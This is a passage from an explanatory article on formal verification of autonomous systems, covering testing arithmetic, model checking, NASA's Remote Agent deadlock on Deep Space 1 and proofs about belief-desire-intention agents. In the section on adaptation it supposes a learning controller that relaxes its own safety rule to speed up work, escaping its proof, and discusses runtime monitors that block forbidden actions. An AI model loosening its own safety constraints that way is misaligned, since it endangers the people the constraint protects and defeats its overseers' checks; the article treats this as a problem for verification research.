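# Formal verification of adaptive autonomous systems that take over human decisions

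## Why handing decisions to software calls for proof, and what a proof is

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove or disprove that a system meets a stated requirement. Engineers have long applied it to computer chips and communication protocols, and researchers now apply it to autonomous systems, including spacecraft, driverless cars and software agents. People give an autonomous system a goal, and it works out how to achieve it with little human intervention. This definition follows *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024), the consensus view of a working group of the engineering association IEEE. The working group would not call an assembly-line robot autonomous, however long it runs unattended, because the factory controls its surroundings so tightly that engineers can predict every decision it makes.

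Many autonomous systems are also adaptive, meaning their behaviour depends on data or experience. Some plan as they run, some learned from examples before they were put into use, and some keep adjusting themselves during use. Adaptation lets a system cope with conditions its designers could not list in advance. Because those conditions could not be listed, it is also hard to prove anything about the system beforehand.

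### What a person brings to a decision

Delegation here means moving a decision and the power to act on it from a person to software. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, trace it back to the hammer, whose user controlled it completely, understood why it worked, and knew both the rules for using it and when to break them. Users of more complex machines gave up control of basic operations. The owner of a self-driving car gives up more, since the car must take over the duty of obeying traffic law. In the most extreme case, the software replaces the person altogether.

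Some of what the person supplied is hard to write down. People expect a human decision-maker to do something "reasonable" in an unforeseen situation, and Leahy and colleagues point out that this word is hard to turn into requirements. Sometimes the reasonable act breaks a rule, as when a driver swerves onto the wrong side of the road to avoid a crash. A person can also answer for the choice afterwards. Fisher and colleagues compare a car that speeds because it holds a wrong value for the speed limit with one that speeds because only speeding will avoid an accident. An investigator needs to know which happened, but the speedometer reading is the same in both cases. Finally, a person on the spot can refuse to continue.

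Software weakens that last safeguard by acting quickly, at a distance and in many copies. A digital flight-control program handles ten or more inputs a second, too many for anyone to review. Distance and numbers both played a part in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to about 30% of the city. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote human to confirm. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), this had worked in smaller outages. This time the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, and the humans fell behind when requests spiked. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) noted that the outage also knocked out cellular networks. More than 1,500 cars stalled, people had to retrieve vehicles by hand at least 63 times, and an ambulance was delayed by 40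 minutes, according to SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the county transportation authority's account of a later hearing. At that hearing Waymo declined to disclose the ratio of remote operators to cars. It responded to the failure with a fleet-wide update that lets the cars cross dark junctions "more decisively", which delegates more of the decision to software.

Fifteen hundred human drivers would each have made their own judgement at those junctions, some of them badly, whereas the robotaxis shared one design and one queue for help.

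People can trust such a fleet without it deserving their trust. A few months without incident are enough to produce trust, but the fleet is trustworthy only if it will in fact do what its users rely on it to do. Society has long used certification to help people trust the human professionals who deserve it, a practice that Fisher and colleagues trace back to the craft guilds of the twelfth century. It could also assume that a pilot or a surgeon has ordinary human caution and common sense, which it cannot assume of software. If nobody will be there to judge, answer or intervene when the system acts, the grounds for relying on it have to exist beforehand, in a form that people other than its maker can check. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) ask for this in *Assured Autonomy*, the report of a series of expert workshops, when they call for every assurance to be explicit about what it does and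 does not guarantee.

### How far testing goes

The obvious way to gather such grounds is to run the system and count its failures. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a requirement that there be fewer than one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways. How many accident-free hours would support the claim that a system meets this requirement?

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research organisation RAND, give the formula. If R is the probability of getting through one hour without failure, and the hours are independent, the probability of getting through n hours is R multiplied by itself n times. A tester who wants confidence C therefore needs

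n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

failure-free hours. For C = 0.95 and R = 0.999999 the top line is about −3.0 and the bottom line about −0.000001, so n is about 3 million hours. One vehicle driving day and night would need some 340 years. A test plan that tolerates a single accident needs about 4.7 million hours.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) distinguishes two meanings of "95% confidence". In the classical sense used above, it describes how strict the test was. A vehicle with a failure rate of exactly one per million hours would have had a 95% chance of failing at least once in those 3 million hours. In the Bayesian sense, it is the probability that the failure rate is below the limit, which depends on what the assessor had reason to believe before the test.

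The amount of testing required becomes impractical as the stakes rise. Human drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they kill no more often. A hundred cars running round the clock at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to do this. Estimating the driverless cars' death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet. For aircraft software with an allowed failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour flight, Butler and Finelli calculate in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that the expected test time is ten billion hours. Ten thousand copies tested in parallel would need 114 years.

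Fixing faults as they appear brings diminishing gains in reliability. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports tests of a command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose by a factor of 3.6, while the total time spent testing rose by a factor of almost 12. Faults that cause frequent failures are removed first, and the remaining ones take longer and longer to find. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the general point in 1969: "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs" (quoted in *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots*, Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025).

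This arithmetic also assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, agrees that the assumption is normally wrong but defends the calculation as a best case, because a claim that fails even under this assumption is certainly too optimistic. A repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make things. The only way they know to gain confidence in the repair is another long run without failure. Real fleets change all the time. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) analyses 648 Waymo crash reports from June 2025 to April 2026, which involve three versions of the software.

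Old evidence keeps some value after conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much in a mild case, where the same car drives in the same city and only the season changes, from winter to summer. If an assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous, then on cautious assumptions 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios count as much as about 120 summer ones, and more winter driving soon stops helping. The paper leaves for later work changes to the car's own software, which are normal for a system that learns from every trip.

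### A proof small enough to check by hand

The alternative to watching a system is to reason about how it works. This requires a specification, which is a requirement precise enough to prove or refute, and a model, which is a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings.

For example, a robot arm works in a fenced cell with one gate. The gate is open or closed and the arm is still or moving, which makes four combinations, called states. At the start, the gate is closed and the arm is still. The controller has four actions.

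| Action | Allowed when | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Open gate | Gate closed and arm still | Gate open |
| Close gate | Gate open | Gate closed |
| Start arm | Gate closed and arm still | Arm moving |
| Stop arm | Arm moving | Arm still |

The specification is that the arm never moves while the gate is open. We can check it by following every possible action. At the start, the gate is closed and the arm is still, and the controller can either open the gate or start the arm. If it opens the gate, its only next action is to close it. If it starts the arm, its only next action is to stop it. Both routes lead back to the start, so the model can reach only three states. The arm never moves with the gate open in any of them, which completes the proof. When a computer does this search automatically, the technique is called model checking. It is the dominant technique in the field. Azaiez and colleagues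 found it in 130 of the 181 papers on autonomous robots they surveyed.

Suppose a programmer forgets the words "and arm still" in the first row. The search then finds a run of two steps, start arm and then open gate, that ends in the forbidden state. Such a run is called a counterexample, and an engineer can replay it to see what went wrong. A tester might run the faulty controller for weeks and miss the error if nobody asked to open the gate while the arm was moving.

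Listing states soon becomes impractical. Forty yes-or-no variables already give more than a trillion combinations, and a quantity like speed has infinitely many values. A proof can instead use an invariant, which is a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves, so it always holds. Here the invariant is "the gate is closed or the arm is still", which is true at the start. Closing the gate makes the first half true, and stopping the arm makes the second half true. Opening the gate requires a still arm and leaves it still, and starting the arm requires a closed gate and leaves it closed. Since all four actions preserve the invariant, it holds for runs of any length, with the actions in any order.

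Every result in formal verification is conditional: the property holds if the model and its assumptions hold. The gate proof assumes that the switch on the gate reports correctly, that the gate is the only way in, and that the arm stops the instant it receives the command. But a heavy arm may coast for half a second, during which the controller records it as still and lets the gate open. A worker could be hurt even though the proof is correct. No technique removes this gap between a formal description and the real product. Littlewood and Strigini regard it as the more fundamental of two problems with proofs. The other is that proofs can contain mistakes, which they expect better techniques to reduce greatly.

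Validation checks for that gap by comparing the model and the specification with what people need and how the world is, whereas verification only compares the model with the specification. The coasting arm is a fault in the model, but the specification can be faulty too. Suppose a worker walks into the cell, a colleague closes the gate behind her, and the arm starts. The controller has met its specification, but people wanted nobody to be within reach of a moving arm. No proof about gates will reveal that the specification is wrong.

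### Three kinds of adaptation

The gate controller never changes. What happens to its proof if it does depends on how.

Suppose first that a planner chooses the order of the actions, composing a new plan for each job. Nobody can list its plans before deployment, but the proof still holds as long as the planner can take only the four actions in the table, because the invariant holds for them in any order. Other properties may not hold. For example, a planner that opens and closes the gate forever satisfies the specification but finishes no work. Planners also rely on a built-in description of the machine and its surroundings, and Leahy and colleagues insist that these descriptions be verified along with the software that uses them.

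Or suppose the factory replaces the gate switch with a camera and a neural network, which learned from labelled pictures to tell an open gate from a closed one and then stopped learning. This is called a frozen network. Its function doesn't change, so a proof about it stays valid until someone retrains it. But it is hard to specify what to prove, because nobody can write down which of all possible images show a closed gate. Most of the risk now lies in the assumption that the controller knows the state of the gate. That assumption was almost trivial with a switch, but with the network it may hold only in the light and weather that the training pictures covered. A guarantee's operating conditions are the range of situations in which it is meant to hold, and with a frozen network much depends on stating them honestly. Only 31 of the 181 papers in the survey by Azaiez and colleagues verified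 a system with a learned component of this general type.

The hardest case is a controller that keeps changing in use. It might tune its own rules to save time and relax the first row of the table because opening the gate slightly early speeds up the work. The proof made before deployment would then no longer cover the controller in use. Engineers can instead prove the property for every setting the learning could reach. They can also put a fixed component, called a runtime monitor, between the learning part and the motors to block any forbidden action. Or they can repeat the verification after each change, a job that Leahy and colleagues hope future research will let the system do itself. All three options have drawbacks. Leahy and colleagues observe that a monitor can detect that a car's brakes have weakened but cannot by itself choose between braking earlier and stopping altogether. If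 a system re-verifies itself, someone still has to verify the part that does so.

### Why no program can check every program

No tool can correctly determine, for every piece of software, whether it is safe. This follows from a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice's theorem covers any property of what programs do, as opposed to how their text looks, that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has such a property. The proof relies on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no procedure can decide for every program whether it ever finishes. Suppose a universal checker existed for the property "never sends the command to open the gate". Take any program P, and write a new program that runs P with its output suppressed and sends the command once P has finished. The new program has the property exactly when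 P runs forever, so the checker would settle Turing's question for every P, which is impossible. Rice's theorem still allows proofs about one particular program, as with the gate, and a model with finitely many states can always be checked by exhaustive search, given enough time and memory. The theorem also allows a checker that sometimes answers "unknown". Engineers can choose what they build, and Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation*, written at NASA, that proof is tractable only for systems designed to allow it.

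### Pilots and medicines

Passengers board aircraft without proof that the pilot will fly safely, and doctors prescribe drugs that work for reasons nobody fully understands. People accept a record of results in both cases, so requiring more of software needs a justification.

Good evidence supports the objection. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, with 82% fewer injury-causing crashes and 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than the human benchmark. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles that found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. Littlewood and Strigini, despite their doubts about testing, accept that a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce risk, because human surgeons fail fairly often.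 Bishop, a software-reliability researcher at City University in London, argues that outside safeguards, combined with repairing faults found in service, justify stronger safety claims than testing before release could.

The objection is right about frequent failures. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a few million miles can be enough to answer questions about injuries or ordinary crashes. The objection is weaker for rare disasters. Waymo's total comes close to their 275 million miles, but that figure applies to miles driven without a single death by a system that stays the same. A drug stays the same after its trial, and pilots change slowly, with one pilot's lapse not spreading to every cockpit at once. But a software fleet can change overnight, and all of it can fail at once, as happened in San Francisco. Crash rates do not count delayed ambulances. Someone must also bear the risk while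 the record builds up. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes staged deployment, which limits that risk by keeping early use small and expanding it as safe operation accumulates.

Proofs and safe operating records depend on each other as evidence, though regulators of aircraft and of medical devices may weigh them differently. Strigini stresses that how much a safe record proves depends heavily on what there was reason to believe before it began, and a proof is one way to justify that belief. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) shows that strong prior confidence could cut the required failure-free miles to a feasible number. For the most extreme requirements, however, Littlewood and Strigini found that combining evidence helps but still falls short. A proof in turn rests on assumptions that need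 statistical support. For example, engineers can learn how often the gate switch misreports only by counting its errors.

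## NASA's Remote Agent: a deadlock in space of a kind already found on the ground

In May 1999 a program called Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1, a NASA probe that was testing twelve new technologies. Within a day the program got stuck because of an error in its code. Researchers had found the same kind of error two years earlier, when they applied formal verification to a different part of the program.

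### What the controllers handed over

Ground teams normally fly a probe by sending it lists of timed commands that they have checked against the craft's operating rules. A traditional planetary mission needs a ground crew of 100 to 300 people for its whole duration, according to *The New Millennium Remote Agent* (Muscettola, Nayak and colleagues, 1998). Commands from Earth also can't reach a spacecraft when it is behind a planet, and sometimes they would arrive too late to help.

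Remote Agent received goals instead. Its mission profile held only two, to spend an hour a day working out the spacecraft's orbit and to run the ion engine for at most 12 hours (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, *Remote Agent Experiment*, 2000). A planner turned these into a schedule. Working out the orbit, for example, required photographs of certain asteroids, so the planner got a list of them from the navigation software and scheduled the turns needed to point the camera at them. A second component, the executive, broke each task into commands and sent them one at a time. The third, Livingstone, compared sensor readings with a model of the hardware, diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. If a repair failed, the planner made a new plan. The agent adapted only by planning as it ran. It could not learn, as the trade journalist McHale noted at the time.

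Nayak, Bernard and colleagues (1999), in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, describe a "safety net" that let ground controllers or the spacecraft's own fault-protection software disable the agent completely with a single command. Every message between the agent and the rest of the flight software went through one program, which could disconnect the agent and then stop it. The fault-protection software reacted slightly later than the agent, so the agent could try to handle any fault first but lost control if it took too long.

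With this in place, the agent could endanger the spacecraft only by using too much memory, processor time or radio bandwidth, or by sending improper commands. The team ran a script that used up those resources to see what would happen. Engineers reviewed records of test runs to guard against improper commands.

### Checking the executive with SPIN

The executive was hard to test because it ran many tasks at once. A processor switches between tasks at moments nobody controls, so the same inputs can lead to different orders of steps. As Pecheur points out in *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA*, software that passes a test can therefore still fail the next time the same scenario comes up.

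A model checker controls the switching between processes and can try every order. In April and May 1997, a group at NASA's Ames Research Center applied a model checker called SPIN to the core services of the executive. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes this work in detail. SPIN checks models written in its own language, Promela, which represents a system as a set of processes that run side by side and share variables.

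The main limit on model checking is state explosion, the rapid growth in the number of states as tasks are added. Suppose that every task has ten steps. Two tasks can interleave in 184,756 different orders, but many of these pass through the same states, and the tasks can be at only 11 × 11 = 121 combinations of positions. Each further task multiplies that number by 11, so ten tasks have about 26 billion combinations, even before the model includes any variables. SPIN saves some work by skipping orders that differ only in ways that cannot affect the result, but the people who build the model still have to leave out most of the program.

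The Ames group reduced about 3,000 lines of the executive's Lisp code to a 500-line model with a limited number of tasks. The model kept the operations on a single data structure, the lock table. When a task needs a condition to hold while it runs, such as the camera being on, it locks that condition in the table so that no other task can change it. Equipment can still fail, so a watchdog task compares the table with a database of what is currently true on board. If a locked condition no longer holds, the watchdog interrupts the tasks that depend on it.

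Building the model took 12 person-weeks over six calendar weeks, and checking it took about one week. Each run explored between 3,000 and 200,000 states in at most 20 seconds.

The group checked two properties. The release property requires a task to release all its locks before it terminates, and the group tested it by inserting a check at the end of each task. The abort property requires that if a locked condition fails, every task relying on it will be terminated. The group wrote it in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events:

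`[] (property_broken -> <> tasks_informed)`

The square brackets mean "always" and the diamond means "eventually". The formula means that at every moment of every run, if a locked condition has broken, the tasks that depend on it are stopped, then or later. Unlike the invariant for the robot arm and its gate, which ruled out something bad, this formula requires something necessary to happen. No test of limited length can refute it, since the tasks might still be stopped later. SPIN refutes it by finding a run in which they are never stopped, for instance because the model loops forever. It turns the opposite of the formula into a small machine that accepts only runs that break the property, then explores this machine and the model together, looking for a run that both allow. If there is none, the property holds for the model.

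Neither property held. SPIN's searches led the group to five errors, of which one broke the release property and three broke the abort property. The fifth made some code run twice, which was harmless. The release property failed because the programmers had left the release itself unprotected, although they had made sure that a task interrupted anywhere else would give up its locks. If the watchdog interrupted a task during the release, the task ended with the lock still in place. The executive's programmers told the group that testing would probably not have found these errors.

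### How a task misses an event

One of the errors that broke the abort property was in how the watchdog goes to sleep. The watchdog sleeps when it has nothing to do and wakes when an event occurs, meaning a change to the lock table or the database. Events can also occur while it is busy, so each kind of event has a counter that goes up by one each time it occurs. Before going to sleep, the watchdog compares the counters with the values it last read, and it sleeps only if none have changed.

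SPIN found a run in which an event arrives after the watchdog's comparison but before it goes to sleep. The counter goes up too late for the comparison, so the watchdog sleeps without detecting the broken condition.

The code that failed in flight had the same pattern, but it was more dangerous there because the two tasks depended on each other. Task A waits for event 1, which task B sends, and B waits for event 2, which A sends.

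| Step | What happens | Counter for event 1 | Value A last saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A compares the two numbers and finds no new event | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | The processor switches to B, which sends event 1; A is not asleep yet, so the signal wakes nobody | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | B goes to sleep until event 2 arrives | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | The processor switches back to A, which goes to sleep until event 1 arrives | 5 | 4 |

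A cannot send event 2 until B wakes it, and B sleeps until A sends event 2. Neither can ever continue, which is called a deadlock.

The remedy is for A to make the comparison and go to sleep within a single critical section, a stretch of code during which the processor may not switch to another task. Step 2 can then no longer come between the two. Event 1 arrives either before the comparison, so A reads the new number and stays awake, or after A is asleep, so the signal wakes it. Havelund and colleagues had suggested this repair for the watchdog in 1997.

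### Twenty hours in control

Remote Agent took over Deep Space 1 shortly after 11 a.m. Pacific time on Monday 17 May 1999. It made a plan, handled a simulated fault that left the camera stuck on, photographed asteroids and started the ion engine. At about 7 a.m. on Tuesday the team noticed that the agent had not shut the engine down when it should have. The executive was stuck, but the rest of the agent was running and the spacecraft was in no danger. Controllers spent the day collecting data from the agent and ended the experiment by command at 4:10 p.m., according to a statement from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) printed in SpaceDaily's *Bug In Deep Space Infects HAL* (1999). By then the agent had met about 70% of its test objectives. The team found the missing critical section that afternoon.

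The deadlock had not appeared in more than 300 hours of system-level tests on JPL's flight testbed. In JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives*, the planner's developer Nicola Muscettola says the team ran the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing it. If runs in space were like those on the ground, 3,000 runs without a failure would justify 95% confidence that fewer than one run in a thousand fails, by the formula that Kalra and Paddock apply to cars. But when a processor switches tasks depends on the operating system and whatever else is running, and Havelund and colleagues report that nobody had anticipated the conditions that arose in flight.

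### A patch that stayed on the ground

The team quickly wrote a patch. Overnight, it designed a six-hour scenario to cover the remaining objectives and tested the two together. Deep Space 1's managers accepted the scenario on Wednesday but refused the patch because it hadn't been tested enough. They thought the deadlock very unlikely to recur within six hours, and the team had prepared a procedure in case it did.

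The project had handled changes this way all year. From January 1999 a board had to approve every correction to the agent's code. It turned down 18 of 66 requests, including six of the last ten. Each fix altered a system that had already been through rounds of testing, and there was less and less time to repeat the tests. The board often preferred to keep a known bug and choose scenarios that would not trigger it. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can do more harm than the original fault, which supports that preference. A model checker can repeat its search on a corrected model within seconds, but on that Wednesday nobody had a model of the faulty code.

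The unpatched agent flew again on Friday 21 May. This time a message about the state of the ion engine was lost between the flight software and the agent, so the agent's record of that state no longer matched the engine. The mismatch was harmless, and the agent met its remaining objectives. The team had known that the agent was vulnerable to lost messages and had treated the problem as outside the scope of the experiment.

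### Finding the error again in a weekend

On that Friday the Remote Agent team gave the Ames verification group the executive's source code, without saying where the error was, and challenged the group to see how long formal methods would take to find it. The group wanted an answer before the team came back on Monday. It called the exercise a "clean room" experiment because its members had no contact with the people who had found the bug. They knew only that the agent had failed in an exchange of signals between a planning process and an executive process.

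Half of the group read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. On Saturday afternoon they gave these lines to the other half, explaining how the code worked but not what looked wrong. By Sunday morning the second half had an abstract model, and the model checker found the same deadlock that had occurred in space.

The group wrote this model in Java and checked it with Java PathFinder, which translated Java into Promela automatically. The group had built the tool after its 1997 work, when translating Lisp into Promela by hand took too long. The group chose Java because it was a mainstream language with parallel tasks built in. Remote Agent was in Lisp, so the group still had to translate from Lisp to Java by hand, but the model was small and took only about two hours to write.

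The 1997 search is better evidence for model checking than the weekend's work, because nobody in 1997 knew of any error. During the weekend, the team knew there was an error to find. Members of both halves of the team also noticed that the code resembled the 1997 watchdog error, which Havelund and colleagues say did a great deal to narrow the search. The model checker then confirmed a suspicion that came from reading the code.

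### What the verification had not covered

Programmers wrote the faulty code after the 1997 verification had ended, which is why the executive contained the same kind of error that the group had found, and knew how to fix, two years earlier. The verification had covered only one version of one part of the program. The Ames group had set out to evaluate a technique and had neither the task nor the resources to keep checking the executive as it grew.

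Ron Garret, who designed the language for programming the executive, offered a further explanation decades later in *LISP in Space*, an episode of the CoRecursive podcast. He says that the language's constructs ruled out deadlocks, and that a formal proof confirmed this. But a colleague could not get the effect he needed with those constructs and used lower-level Lisp instead. Garret blames himself for never telling the colleague that the guarantee depended on staying within the language. He calls his memory of the episode fuzzy, and Havelund and colleagues report a search that found errors, not a proof that there were none. But the code they printed fits his account, because it reads an event counter belonging to Garret's language through a notation that Lisp programmers normally need only for names a package keeps private.

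If SPIN had found no errors in 1997, that result would have been less certain than the five errors it did find. An engineer can follow a counterexample through the real code, and all five errors turned out to be real. But the group simplified the program by judgement, without proving that the simplifications preserved its errors, so SPIN could have missed an error in a part the modellers left out. Pecheur mentions that some people therefore regard model checking as a way of proving systems wrong.

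The weekend model simplified the event counter in this way. The real counter grows without limit, which would give the model infinitely many states, so the group made it count 0, 1, 2 and then return to 0. Three events in quick succession would bring this counter back to its starting value, and a task comparing the numbers would detect no change. The group later built a tool that replaces the counters with yes-or-no facts, such as whether the value a task last read equals the current count. The tool uses an automatic prover to make sure the simplified program still covers everything the original can do.

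Bernard and colleagues concluded that the executive deserved more formal verification. Their tests had concentrated on the spacecraft descriptions that the agent reasoned with, and tested its general-purpose software only as a side effect. Since that software would stay the same from mission to mission, missions could share the work of verifying it.

The 1997 work did not cover the planner, the component that most worried the mission controllers. Proving what an agent will choose requires a different kind of model. The planner might have to replan at any of the 172,800 seconds in the two-day scenario. The team worked out 25 moments at which the shape of the plan would change and ran 88 tests around them. It concluded that the planner would fail to find a plan in time at about 0.5% of starting moments, and prepared procedures for such failures.

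In flight, the planner reached its first plan differently than the team had seen on the ground, which alarmed the people watching. The plan was correct, and the difference arose because the spacecraft and the testbed had different files of target asteroids. Bernard and colleagues admit that their discomfort was similar to the objections of autonomy's critics.

Havelund, Groce and colleagues later used SPIN to check the descriptions that planners work from. *Automated Testing of Planning Models* reports their work on Aspen, a planner that flew on the satellite Earth Observing-1. In a small example about a drilling rover, they used SPIN to try to prove that no plan ends with the rover sending its data. The counterexample was a plan in which the rover sent its data before it had drilled anything. The description was missing a requirement that the data store be full before sending. Such a check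 shows which plans a description permits, but not which of them the planner's search will pick.

Bernard and colleagues reported that no method yet existed for characterising Remote Agent's behaviour in novel situations, so they found it hard to say exactly which situations it was guaranteed to handle correctly.

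## Proving what a software agent will choose: search robots, satellites and cruise control

Researchers checked how the executive in NASA's Remote Agent coordinated tasks, but not what its planner would choose. In *Practical verification of decision-making in agent-based autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2014) set out to verify a system's choices. They wrote the part that replaces the pilot or operator as a separate program, in a language that makes the reasons for each choice explicit, and then model checked that program.

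### A program with explicit reasons

The satellite example illustrates this separation. A conventional control system fires the thrusters to follow a path, using measurements such as a fuel pressure of 65.3. The decision-maker above it decides what to do when a thruster fails, for example whether to switch fuel lines or give up the manoeuvre. It needs only yes-or-no facts, so a layer between the two translates the measurements. When the pressure in a thruster's output line drops below 1, this layer adds the statement that the thruster is broken.

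The decision-maker is a belief-desire-intention agent. Its beliefs are the statements it holds about itself and its surroundings, some of which may be false. Its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) traces the model to the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of people as planning agents, which Rao and Georgeff turned into a formal logic.

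Dennis and colleagues program their agents in the GWENDOLEN language. A program consists mainly of plans, each with a trigger, a condition on the agent's beliefs and a list of steps. In one plan, a robot searching rubble for a survivor marks its current square as empty and moves on if it believes that the square holds no person and that another square is unchecked. The agent adapts by switching plans when its beliefs change, but it doesn't learn new plans. The group leaves agents that learn plans for later work. Such agents might have to check each new plan before using it.

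A "belief" here is only an entry in a list, so a model checker can look it up. The group's checker, Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), builds on a later version of the tool that found Remote Agent's deadlock. That version runs the Java program itself on a special virtual machine, rather than translating it into SPIN's language as the earlier version did. The virtual machine can return to an earlier choice and try the other branch. AJPF therefore checks the code the agent will use in operation, as *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) points out, and nobody has to simplify that code by hand first.

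### Every combination of inputs

The agent still needs input from a world. Dennis and colleagues read through the translation layer's code and list every belief it could add, rather than simulating a world. Whenever the agent acts, it receives a random selection from this list, and AJPF follows every possible selection as a separate branch.

The cruise-control agent has four incoming beliefs: the gap to the car in front is safe, the car has reached the speed limit, the driver is accelerating, and the driver is braking. Each can be present or absent, which gives 16 combinations. Five beliefs would give 32, and the seven in the lane-changing version give 128. A new combination can arrive at every step, so five beliefs allow 32 × 32 = 1,024 different histories after two steps and more than a thousand trillion after ten. As with Remote Agent, the search stays finite because many histories lead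 to the same state.

Assumptions can reduce the number of combinations. Assuming that the driver never brakes and accelerates at once removes 8 of the 32. Dennis and colleagues kept these cases because a faulty sensor could report both. For the satellites, they had to remove many combinations, since the beliefs about being close to one of eight named positions and the three about broken thrusters alone allow 2,048. They therefore checked a satellite that could receive only one of the positions, the middle of a line.

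They also assumed that reasoning takes no time, so that inputs change only when the agent acts. This greatly reduces the search, but it leaves out events that arrive while the agent is still reasoning, such as the one Remote Agent's watchdog missed.

### "Safe" and "believes it is safe"

For the car, the obvious requirement is that it accelerates only when the gap is safe. In the notation used for Remote Agent, where the square brackets mean "always", this is

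`[] (accelerate -> safe)`

Proving it takes a model of both cars, the road and the sensors. Dennis and colleagues argue that such a model hides its assumptions deep in its code, where even the people who built it may overlook them. They proved this instead:

`[] (A accelerate -> B safe)`

A means that the agent's latest action was to accelerate, and B means that the agent believes the gap is safe. Both are facts about the program, so the proof needs no model of the road. Suppose a programmer had omitted the condition "believes the gap is safe" from the plan for responding to the accelerator pedal. AJPF would find a run in which the driver presses the pedal and the car speeds up even though the agent does not believe the gap is safe.

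The group's general aim is to show that an agent never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe. The formula for the car is slightly stronger because it also rules out accelerating when the agent has no information about the gap, and so believes neither that the gap is safe nor that it is unsafe.

### Rescue robots, satellites and cars

All the proofs in the table ran on a laptop with a 2.8 GHz processor.

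| Agent | Property proved | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search robot on a 3 × 3 grid | If it believes it can leave, it believes it has found the person or that the area is empty | 52 | 31 s |
| One satellite, no faults | If planning and flying the plan succeed, it eventually believes it is holding its position | 33 | 12 s |
| One satellite, any thruster may fail | On the same assumptions, it eventually believes it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 1 h 19 min |
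| Leader of four satellites | If all respond, whenever it believes they form a square it will eventually believe they form a line | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min |
| Cruise control, one lane | It accelerates only if it believes the gap is safe | 7,127 | 7 min |
| Cruise control, changing lanes | It moves left or right only if it believes that side is safe | 8,366 | 23 min |

A second robot joins the search robot to lift rubble off the survivor. If every message between the two arrives, once the searcher believes it has found a person, the lifter will eventually believe that the person is free. Checking the pair together took 254 states, while checking each robot alone took 52 and 28, with a short logical argument to combine the two results. In another version, the lifter keeps removing rubble until its sensors report that the person is clear. That report may never come, so the group could not prove that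 the lifter will believe the person is free, only that it will form the intention to free the person.

The satellite software is the most realistic test, because its programmers did not write it with verification in mind. They had already tested it in simulation, where a "gremlin" program broke hardware at chosen moments, and on physical mock-ups that they pushed off course by hand. Model checking still showed that the agent had no suitable plan if a thruster broke after the agent had abandoned a manoeuvre, or if a repaired thruster broke again. The programmers added plans for both cases.

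The group could also prove that a satellite with a fault in one thruster will come to believe it has reached its position, assuming that switching fuel lines always repairs the fault. Stating the same assumptions for all three thrusters made the state machine for the formula too large to build in a reasonable time. The checks on the formation did not cover thruster failures, corrupted messages or malicious senders.

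AJPF is very slow, which Dennis and colleagues call their most urgent problem. It took 79 minutes to search 16,609 states, whereas SPIN could search more than ten times as many states of the Remote Agent model within seconds. A state of a real program takes much more computation than a state of a hand-made model. Enlarging the search robot's grid from 9 squares to 36 increased the number of states from 52 to 187, but the time rose from 31 seconds to 14 minutes because GWENDOLEN evaluates the robot's reasoning rules inefficiently.

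### What a false belief does to the proof

When people delegate a decision to a software agent, there is a good case for verifying the choice itself. Engineers can search through everything the agent might decide. They can't do this for a pilot, so safety analyses of aircraft usually assume that a pilot with the right information will try to fly safely. A proof also helps investigators after a crash. If the agent provably never accelerates unless it believes the gap is safe, they can concentrate on where the false belief came from.

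But the search robot can fail to search the area without violating the proof. One theorem is that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it will eventually believe it has visited every square. The robot updates its belief about its location just before it sends the command to move, so if its wheels jammed, it would stay where it was, come to believe it had been everywhere, and still satisfy the theorem. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that handling location this way would be dangerous in practice.

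The cruise-control agent depends in the same way on someone else's calculation. Loos, Platzer and Nistor had proved in 2011 that cars avoid collisions if they keep a certain distance, and the agent's belief that the gap is safe comes from their formula. Elementary mechanics gives the condition
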